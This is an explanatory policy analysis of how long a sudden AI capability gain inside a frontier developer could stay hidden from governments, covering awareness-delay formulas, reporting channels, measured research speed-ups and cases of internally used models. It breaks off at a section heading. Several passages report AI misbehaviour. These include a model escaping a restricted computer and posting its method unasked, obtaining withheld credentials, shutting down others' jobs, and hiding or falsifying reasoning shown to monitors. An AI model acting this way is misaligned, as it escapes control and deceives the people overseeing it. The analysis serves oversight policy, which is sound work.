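# How long a sudden AI capability gain inside a developer could go unseen by governments

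## What governments would need to know, and how late they could learn it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems use them internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, the news site Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An official who read the article would have learned that stronger models existed, but only roughly what they could do. How long such a gap can last before a government understands it depends on what the company notices, what the law requires it to report, who talks, and how quickly officials grasp what they hear.

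A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A capability gain is a rise in what such a company's best system can do, whether or not the company releases that system. The gain can come from a new model, further training of an old one, or better tools around it.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the system exists but nobody yet relies on it. They concede that the line blurs in practice, because a model can go from experiment to daily use with no clear start date. That is a good reason to start measuring governments' delay at the capability gain rather than at deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the world's most advanced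 systems to exist first inside their developers, and think some may stay there until they are retired. They quote the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

Governments face what economists call information asymmetry, where one party knows what the other needs to know. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001) gives the examples of borrowers, who know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and managers, who know more than shareholders about a firm's profits. Regulators have the same problem. The academy's *Market power and regulation* (2014), an account of Jean Tirole's prize-winning work, describes a regulator that lacks good knowledge of a firm's costs, techniques and product quality. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont also studied why a firm might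 prefer to keep its regulator uninformed. If the firm does well under one contract, the regulator may tighten the next one, so the firm has a reason to hold back. A frontier developer that volunteers news of a striking capability similarly risks inviting restrictions, which gives it a motive to stay quiet but does not establish that any developer has done so.

The asymmetry is worse for a system used only inside the company that developed it. Once a product is on sale, a regulator can learn from users who complain about it, researchers who probe it and competitors who take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents must first know which company to ask and what to ask for, and it lacks that information when a system is purely internal.

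### Existence, capability and use

A government might know that a model exists, what it can do, or how the company uses it, and it could easily know one of these without the others. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably determine any of the three for themselves.

The most basic thing governments would need to know is that a model exists, and sometimes they don't know even that. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, cites a reportedly leaked copy of the department's letter, which listed those two models and no successors. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training later that month. Officials can write such an order only for models they can name. The institute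 adds that the US government has no visibility at all into some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model.

Governments would need to measure a model's capabilities, because its public feats show only some of them. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased version of Claude, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stood for over 150 years. Anyone could infer from this that the model was very strong at mathematics, but they could only guess whether it could break into a power company's network. Tests of the public version can also mislead, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs.

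Use is probably the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the same model could tidy up spreadsheets or help design its own successor. It matters most when the use is AI research. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, brings the next capability gain forward, so what a government has learned about the present model becomes outdated sooner. How steep that acceleration could become is disputed. Depending on how steep it is, a two-month delay could be a minor problem or could mean that a government misses most of what happens. One rough indicator of use would be the computing power a company devotes to its unreleased models, which the America First Policy Institute lists among the things developers could report to the government every month.

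### The awareness delay

The awareness delay is the time from a capability gain to the moment a responsible official understands that it has happened. When the news travels through the developer, the delay has three parts:

awareness delay = recognition lag + reporting lag + comprehension lag

The recognition lag lasts until the developer knows what its system can do. A company can finish training a model well before anyone runs the test that would reveal its most important new skill. The reporting lag runs from that recognition until the information reaches a public body. The comprehension lag is the time the public body then takes to read, check and understand the information, including any time a filing sits unopened.

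The words "responsible official" matter because one part of a government may know something that another does not. Tirole's work on regulation treats the government and its regulatory agency as separate parties, because the agency knows more about the firm than the government does and may withhold some of that knowledge. A technician at a public testing centre may likewise understand a model weeks before anyone with authority does. Governments also learn at different times from one another. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, described a reported request that would let the United States secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Under such an arrangement, the US and British governments would have different awareness delays for the same model.

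Public health officials already split time in much this way. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the authorities, and seven days to complete the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The median time was 6 days for detection and less than one day for notification. The longest delays came before detection, which took up to 157 days, while notification took at most 24.

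Newer figures from Thailand show a similar pattern for unfamiliar hazards. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to mid-2025. The median detection time was under a day overall but 5 days for dangerous and emerging diseases. Once health workers had detected one of those diseases, they notified the authorities on time in 90 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for all events.

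The parallel with AI is loose. Both datasets contain only outbreaks that somebody eventually found, which makes detection look faster than it is. A developer may also fear that reporting a capability gain will hurt its business, which is not usually a worry for a clinic reporting measles. The outbreak figures are a reason to take the recognition lag seriously, but they are little help in estimating how long a reluctant company would withhold what it knows.

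### Several channels at once

News of a capability gain need not wait for the developer's own report. It can reach a government through four main channels:

- Law: statutes oblige developers to report certain incidents and to file periodic summaries.
- Employees: someone inside the company tells a regulator, a legislator or a reporter.
- Outside observation: people beyond the company infer the gain from published results, purchases of chips and power, or the conduct of a system that touches the outside world.
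- Government testing: public officials run their own tests on a model that the company has lent them.

Several public bodies could learn of a sudden capability gain. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services will do the same under the RAISE Act. According to Just Security, these two states are the only US jurisdictions with enforceable duties on frontier developers, and New York's take effect only in January 2027. At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with every major US developer.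 The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency are jointly responsible for building a classified test of models' hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, and the EU's AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose ones.

Governments may also learn of a capability gain through outside auditors. Six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This could shorten a government's delay only if the auditors report to someone outside the company that pays them.

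With several channels open, a government learns when the first credible one delivers. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the number of days after the capability gain at which each credible channel delivers, and C for the comprehension lag. Then:

awareness delay = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) + C

For the legal channel, A is the recognition lag plus the reporting lag, so if that is the only channel, the formula reduces to the earlier sum. Other channels can skip a step. For example, a government tester might find a skill that the developer had missed, in which case A would not include the developer's recognition lag.

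A channel can also fail to inform the government. Fortune (2026) reported that under the US voluntary framework, developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. If the company never plans a release, the testing period never begins, so testing does not affect the minimum. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) proposed moving government evaluations to earlier stages of development, which would let governments learn through testing even about models that are only used internally.

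An invented example shows how the minimum behaves. A model makes a large gain on day 0. The company's staff understand the gain on day 20, and their legal report reaches the state on day 95. An employee also talks to a journalist, whose story appears on day 40. Officials need 10 days to check and understand the first account they take seriously. Suppose the legislature then tightens the law so that the report arrives on day 60 instead.

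| Officials' reaction to the leak | Legal report arrives | Officials understand |
|---|---|---|
| They believe it | Day 95 | Day 50 |
| They believe it | Day 60 | Day 50 |
| They dismiss it | Day 95 | Day 105 |
| They dismiss it | Day 60 | Day 70 |

If officials believe the leak, the faster law helps only if it produces a report before day 40. If they dismiss the leak, or if there is no leak, they have to wait for the legal report, and the faster law saves 35 days. Legislators cannot know in advance whether officials will believe a leak. If belief and dismissal are equally likely, the reform cuts the average delay from 77.5 days to 60.

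Michael Spence showed that a well-informed party can sometimes make a message credible by making a sacrifice to send it. By that reasoning, an employee who gives a name and risks a career should persuade officials more readily than an anonymous one. A developer's boast about its next model requires little sacrifice and may sound like marketing. The formula treats each channel as either credible or not, but two weak rumours from separate places may together convince an official whom neither would have convinced alone. Comprehension time also varies by channel, and a journalist's two paragraphs may take longer to verify than a table of test results. Where that difference is large, the formula should add each channel's own comprehension time before taking the smallest total.

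The delay also has to be calculated separately for a model's existence, capability and use, because a government may learn about one through a given channel without learning about the others. Governments that had not already heard could have learned from the Axios story that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models, but the delays in learning those models' measured capabilities and their role in AI research continued.

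The awareness delay excludes the time a government needs to act once it understands what has happened. Public health officials also treat detection and response separately, since a system can be slow at one and quick at the other. In Thailand, dangerous and emerging diseases took longer to detect than most, yet health workers completed the early response to them within the seven-day target 99 percent of the time.

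## How fast capability could rise inside one developer

One measure of AI progress is the longest programming task a model can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1 could complete 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and its GPT-5 could complete 3-hour tasks in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. At the 2025 pace, an official with two-month-old information would have estimated the longest task at about two-thirds of its true length, which is a tolerable error for most purposes.

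The error grows with the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster AI progress runs inside a developer than it did before. At a factor of 10, the same two months would hide more than a year and a half of progress. Researchers disagree about whether any developer will reach such a factor, and most of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop in AI research.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer puts its best model to work on AI research. The model writes code, runs experiments and reads the results alongside the human staff, so the company finds improvements sooner. Some improvements make training more efficient, which gives the company a better model from the same chips. Others let the same chips run more copies of a model at once. The company then puts the better model, or the extra copies, to work on the next round of research, expanding its research workforce without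 new hires or hardware.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish this software loop from loops in which AI also improves chip technology or the whole chain of production behind chips. The software loop is most relevant to secrecy because better software can run in a data centre the developer already has, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build and is easy to photograph.

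The loop accelerates progress only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Forethought, a research nonprofit, describes this balance with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

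Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. But the last one also doubled the AI workforce, which therefore works through the research twice as fast. So:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. If r is below 1, AI still helps, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop dies out. The table shows the effect over five doublings, a 32-fold gain in efficiency, using an invented figure of four months for the first doubling.

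| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 124 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 16 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 11 months |

Nobody knows r well. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, so their range includes cases where the feedback loop dies out. The underlying data are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. It adds that much of the measured progress may come from better training data, or from a few techniques that help mainly at larger scale. If scale matters that much, an AI workforce with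 a fixed stock of chips would improve software less than past progress suggests.

### Forecasts of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). Writers on AI have since loosened the terms, and a takeoff of a few months now usually counts as fast. No reporting rule could keep up with a takeoff that lasts hours, but such rules could make the most difference if takeoff lasts between a few months and a few years.

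Most recent forecasts fall in that range. Davidson and Houlden asked what would happen once AI could do all of AI research. They combined r with guesses about the initial speed-up and about how far software can improve. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

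*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a steeper rise. AI makes a fictional company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about 50 times as fast by autumn 2027, or roughly a year's worth every week. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, follows by the end of that year. In December 2025, members of the same team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They had little direct measurement to rely on at the time.

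### Measured speed-ups

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

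The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

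Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in a private Anthropic report. A factor of about two is therefore a fair working figure for Anthropic in late 2026, but it is much less certain for the industry.

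Anyone looking only at released models could have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress and one jump, at Claude Mythos. That pattern fits less well when the unreleased models are included, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result also surprised people who follow the field professionally. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

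METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's own share below half after accounting for added computing power, which a company has good reason to buy for experiments if AI makes its researchers faster. The cause doesn't change how much progress a delay hides today, but it matters a great deal for next year, because a speed-up that depends on buying chips can grow only as fast as the company can buy them.

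The speed-up factor is easily confused with claims about staff productivity, which are usually much higher. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required labour speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

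That agreement could be a coincidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them four times as productive, while Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an estimate by Greenblatt of about 1.6 times. Anthropic thought then that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would do much more than double progress. Because experts disagree this much, an official who hears that a company's researchers have become ten times as productive should not assume a tenfold speed-up in progress when calculating what a delay hides.

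Measures of activity are even less direct measures of the speed-up factor, though they show where it may be heading. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 workdays from AI agents for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values that use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Nothing suggests that research results have also doubled every month, and OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such figures.

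Anthropic's equivalent is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks and that Claude did the grading. Because Claude graded its own contribution, the level is open to some doubt, although the same grader could still pick up a real trend.

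### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and AI researchers would need it too. Tadepalli uses an equation of Greenblatt's for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If the supply of chips stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would take about 66 times as much labour. A company would struggle to hire that many people, but it could perhaps add that much labour by copying AI workers.

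Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are more doubtful that software progress alone could cause an explosion in capability. Their model assumes that algorithmic progress comes from investment in computing power, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips cannot set off an explosion. This assumption fits the years from 2019 to 2025, when computing power and the length of tasks that AI could complete both grew at steady rates, but AI did little of the research for most of that period. By contrast, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

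Large training runs can also take months, even with extra AI researchers. Those researchers can make training more efficient, which lets the developer shorten a run instead of training a larger model. The developer can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools, without starting a new run from scratch. Long runs probably make progress uneven more than they stop it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, describes a jump in progress and suggests that an unusually large amount of training compute may have caused it. If so, the pace could fall back afterwards. A government that heard about a jump like that two months late would have missed eight months of ordinary progress, even with no feedback loop.

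Some research tasks are also hard to automate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently. The work left to humans can put a hard limit on how much research speeds up. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, the researcher's output only doubles even if AI does the other half instantly. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued on similar grounds that an eightfold rise in code does not mean eight times as much research. The limit rises only when AI takes over more kinds of work, so the rise from 1 to 26 percent at Anthropic deserves attention despite the way the company measured it.

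The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long stressed how poorly AI systems learn on the job, and earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was that AI had gone from school mathematics competitions to famous open problems in about two years. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics, because a researcher can test a new training method by running it, and developers do not much mind if nobody understands why it works.

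Critics replied that defining a good measure of progress is most of the job, and that a system will learn to game a bad one. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is convincing for making models better at prediction, but less so for choosing which research programme to fund for the next six months, because testing the choice may cost as much as the programme.

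Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that software alone will cause an intelligence explosion within three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts that chance above 50 percent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

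These are personal judgements, and METR's factor of two is compatible with all of them. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters less than it seems for deciding how late a government can safely learn of a capability gain. Even if Erdil's odds are right, legislators would take a sizeable risk by writing a reporting rule that works only at today's pace of progress.

### Converting a delay into hidden progress

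If the speed-up factor s stays constant, a delay of D days hides:

hidden progress = s × D

The answer is in days of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the rate before the speed-up began, which in METR's case is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. California's law generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If progress speeds up by a factor of 10, a delay of that length hides 150 days of ordinary progress, or about five months. At the 2025 pace, the longest task a model could complete grew about two and a half times in five months.

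Officials can use the same multiplication to compare the forecasts. Patel, for example, expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

| Basis for the speed-up factor | s | Ordinary progress hidden by 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 3 weeks |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 4 weeks |
| Davidson and Houlden, 60 percent likely to be exceeded | 3 | 6 weeks |
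| Patel, one year of automated research | 6 | 3 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, 20 percent likely to be exceeded | 10 | 5 months |
| *AI 2027*, autumn 2027 | 50 | 2 years |

The *AI 2027* row somewhat overstates the case because its factor covers algorithms but not the growth of computing power. The figures from Davidson and Houlden and from Patel are averages over about a year, so the pace at the peak would be higher.

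The formula also needs a correction if s grows during the delay, as it would in a takeoff. The hidden progress is then the sum of each day's speed-up factor. If s starts at s₀ and doubles every T days, that comes to:

hidden progress = (s₀ × T / ln 2) × (2^(D/T) − 1)

With a starting factor of 10 and the same 15-day delay, hidden progress rises from five months to six if the factor doubles every 30 days, to about seven if it doubles every 15 days, and to about seventeen if it doubles every 5 days. At today's pace, growth in the factor makes a negligible difference. Even if a factor of 2 doubled over the next year, a 15-day delay would hide less than one extra day of progress.

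This growth adds far more to the progress hidden by a long delay than by a short one. Suppose again that s starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days. A 90-day delay then hides about 8.3 years of ordinary progress, compared with 2.5 years under the simple formula. A 60-day delay hides about 3.6 years, so cutting the delay by a third cuts the hidden progress by more than half.

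## How long models are used inside a company before the public sees them

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. At METR's speed-up factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, the company would have made about 80 days of ordinary progress in that time.

A public announcement limits how long a government can be unaware of a model. A government that hears nothing from the company, its employees or government testers will at least learn of the model then, and the only remaining delay is the time it takes to understand what the model can do. If the company never announces the model, the government could remain unaware of it indefinitely.

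### Why a model stays inside

A model has no single completion date. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then use post-training to turn the raw model into a useful assistant. They save snapshots along the way, and staff can start using an early one while training continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes several such versions. The company changed the training at several points because of how those versions behaved when staff used them, so internal use was part of development.

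Safety work takes up much of the remaining time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, cites OpenAI's report of six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before GPT-4's release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

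The best model may also be too expensive to sell. One researcher in the interview study expected companies to keep their largest models and use them to train cheaper ones, a technique called distillation. Selling access to the large model would let rivals distil it too.

Competition gives companies another reason to delay release. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that can do their work could therefore be worth more in-house than on sale, especially if customers include competitors.

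Some delays protect the public. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic first offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this kind of choice as a game between a defender and an attacker. The attack frequency was 0.34 when both sides received the newest model together, and 0.26 when the defender had it alone and the attacker was one generation behind. These figures come from a calibrated game model, not observed attacks, but the reasoning is sound. It supports delaying a general release but gives no reason to keep a government uninformed.

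Companies also build some models they don't intend to release. Anthropic said "Model 2", an internal model stronger than its flagship Mythos 5, was one of these, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains many such exploratory versions.

### What staff have that customers do not

Staff may have a more powerful tool than customers even when both use the same underlying model, because staff may use helpful-only versions, which lack the usual safeguards. Such internal settings can also reach people outside the company. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a setting at Anthropic that the company meant only for internal use. From May 2025 to April 2026, it turned off the filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000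 outside contractors. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

Models used inside a company can also reach more of its systems. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that staff used the model heavily for coding, for generating data and as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), while the general public had no access. Some of the model's mistakes involved internal systems that a customer's copy could not have reached. Earlier versions obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test job, it also shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else.

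A developer can also run many copies of a model at once on its own computing capacity, as OpenAI does with its agents, so testing a single copy can understate what the company can do.

These differences have led to a dispute over what counts as internal deployment. The usual definition covers only systems that no one outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects it because it leaves out public models that the company gives unusual freedom in-house, and prefers to call the systems it does cover "unreleased models". The distinction matters for lawmakers because a reporting duty limited to unreleased models would end on the day of release, even if staff kept using a less restricted version to build the next model.

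### Danger before release

In early 2025, many developers' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release, much as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published that January, argued that the comparison fails because a powerful model can harm the public before any customer uses it. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were better comparisons because their handlers must take strong precautions long before deployment.

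METR was concerned about three dangers in particular. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A company can end the last two dangers by shutting the model down, but theft remains possible as long as it keeps the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that Chinese hackers could know more about advanced American models than US security officials do. In the worst case, those officials would first learn of a model because someone had stolen it and used it against the United States.

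METR's recommendations included testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecasting capabilities before training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It conceded that secrecy helps somewhat to prevent theft, and did not ask companies to publish everything about their models.

Anthropic adopted a version of the first remedy a year later. For 24 hours in February 2026, it let only a small group use Mythos Preview while specialists checked whether the model might act against the company from within. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, in internal use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Checking before internal use still seems worthwhile,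 but one day was too short to catch rare failures. According to Mills, unreleased models were also behind the intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### The documented cases

To fully measure the gap between a model's development and its release, an outsider would need to know when training ended, when staff began using the model, when signs of it first appeared outside the company, and when the company released it. Developers rarely publish the first two dates.

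Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic had been using it internally for 30 days when Fortune (2026) revealed it on 26 March, after finding a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Some early-access customers were already testing the model. Anthropic disclosed the existence of Model 2 on 14 August in its own risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) summarises the report, which covered models as of 15 July, so Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days before it was disclosed.

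The public learned of the two mathematical models through their results. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6. The research version of Claude became known in November through the Riemann proof.

| Model | End of training | First internal use | First outside sign | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Unknown | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft |
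| OpenAI o3 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 | April 2025 | OpenAI; The Cipher Brief |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Unknown | Unknown | July 2025 | Not by late August 2025 | AI Frontiers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | To selected partners only, 7 April 2026 | Anthropic; Fortune |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Unknown | Unknown, but in heavy use by August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 | Axios; SiliconANGLE |
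| OpenAI's model behind the manuscripts | Unknown | Unknown | 6 October 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | Retraction Watch; Mills |
| Research version of Claude | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | Mills |

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with an exact date for first internal use, so its 42 days are the only direct measurement. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of training and include considerable further tuning. The four months for o3 are not comparable with either figure, because OpenAI had announced the model before they began. Anyone could read that it scored 75 percent on a well-known reasoning test on which GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. A government would have known that the model existed and had this one capability, but little about how OpenAI was using it.

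The length of a gap is also a poor measure of how much capability goes unseen. Anthropic tests its models on 449 real problems from its own research and development. 吕 reports that Model 2 solved 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent. The test ranks models imperfectly, since Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, more than the newer Mythos 5. On a broader index, Model 2's lead was small and uncertain. A government that didn't know about Model 2 for a month therefore missed much less than one that didn't know about Mythos Preview for the same time.

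The table includes only models that somebody eventually revealed, not any that a company is still keeping secret, so it probably understates the longest gaps. Several of the gaps were still open at the last date shown, so their listed lengths are minimums. All seven models come from two companies, both of which publish more than a developer like Safe Superintelligence.

### What the Axios article reported

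The strongest claim that the gap is now large comes from the Axios article of 24 November 2026. The people who spoke to Mills described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. They said the models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

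The sources worried most about controlling the models, which they said had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and so can also teach it to cheat. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

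OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies quoted, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

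The article gives no test scores for the unreleased models, no training dates, and no estimate of how many months ahead they are, so "far more powerful" could mean a lead of three months or a year. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more likely to talk to a reporter. The mathematical results support the sources' account, but only in mathematics.

### Whether the gap is widening

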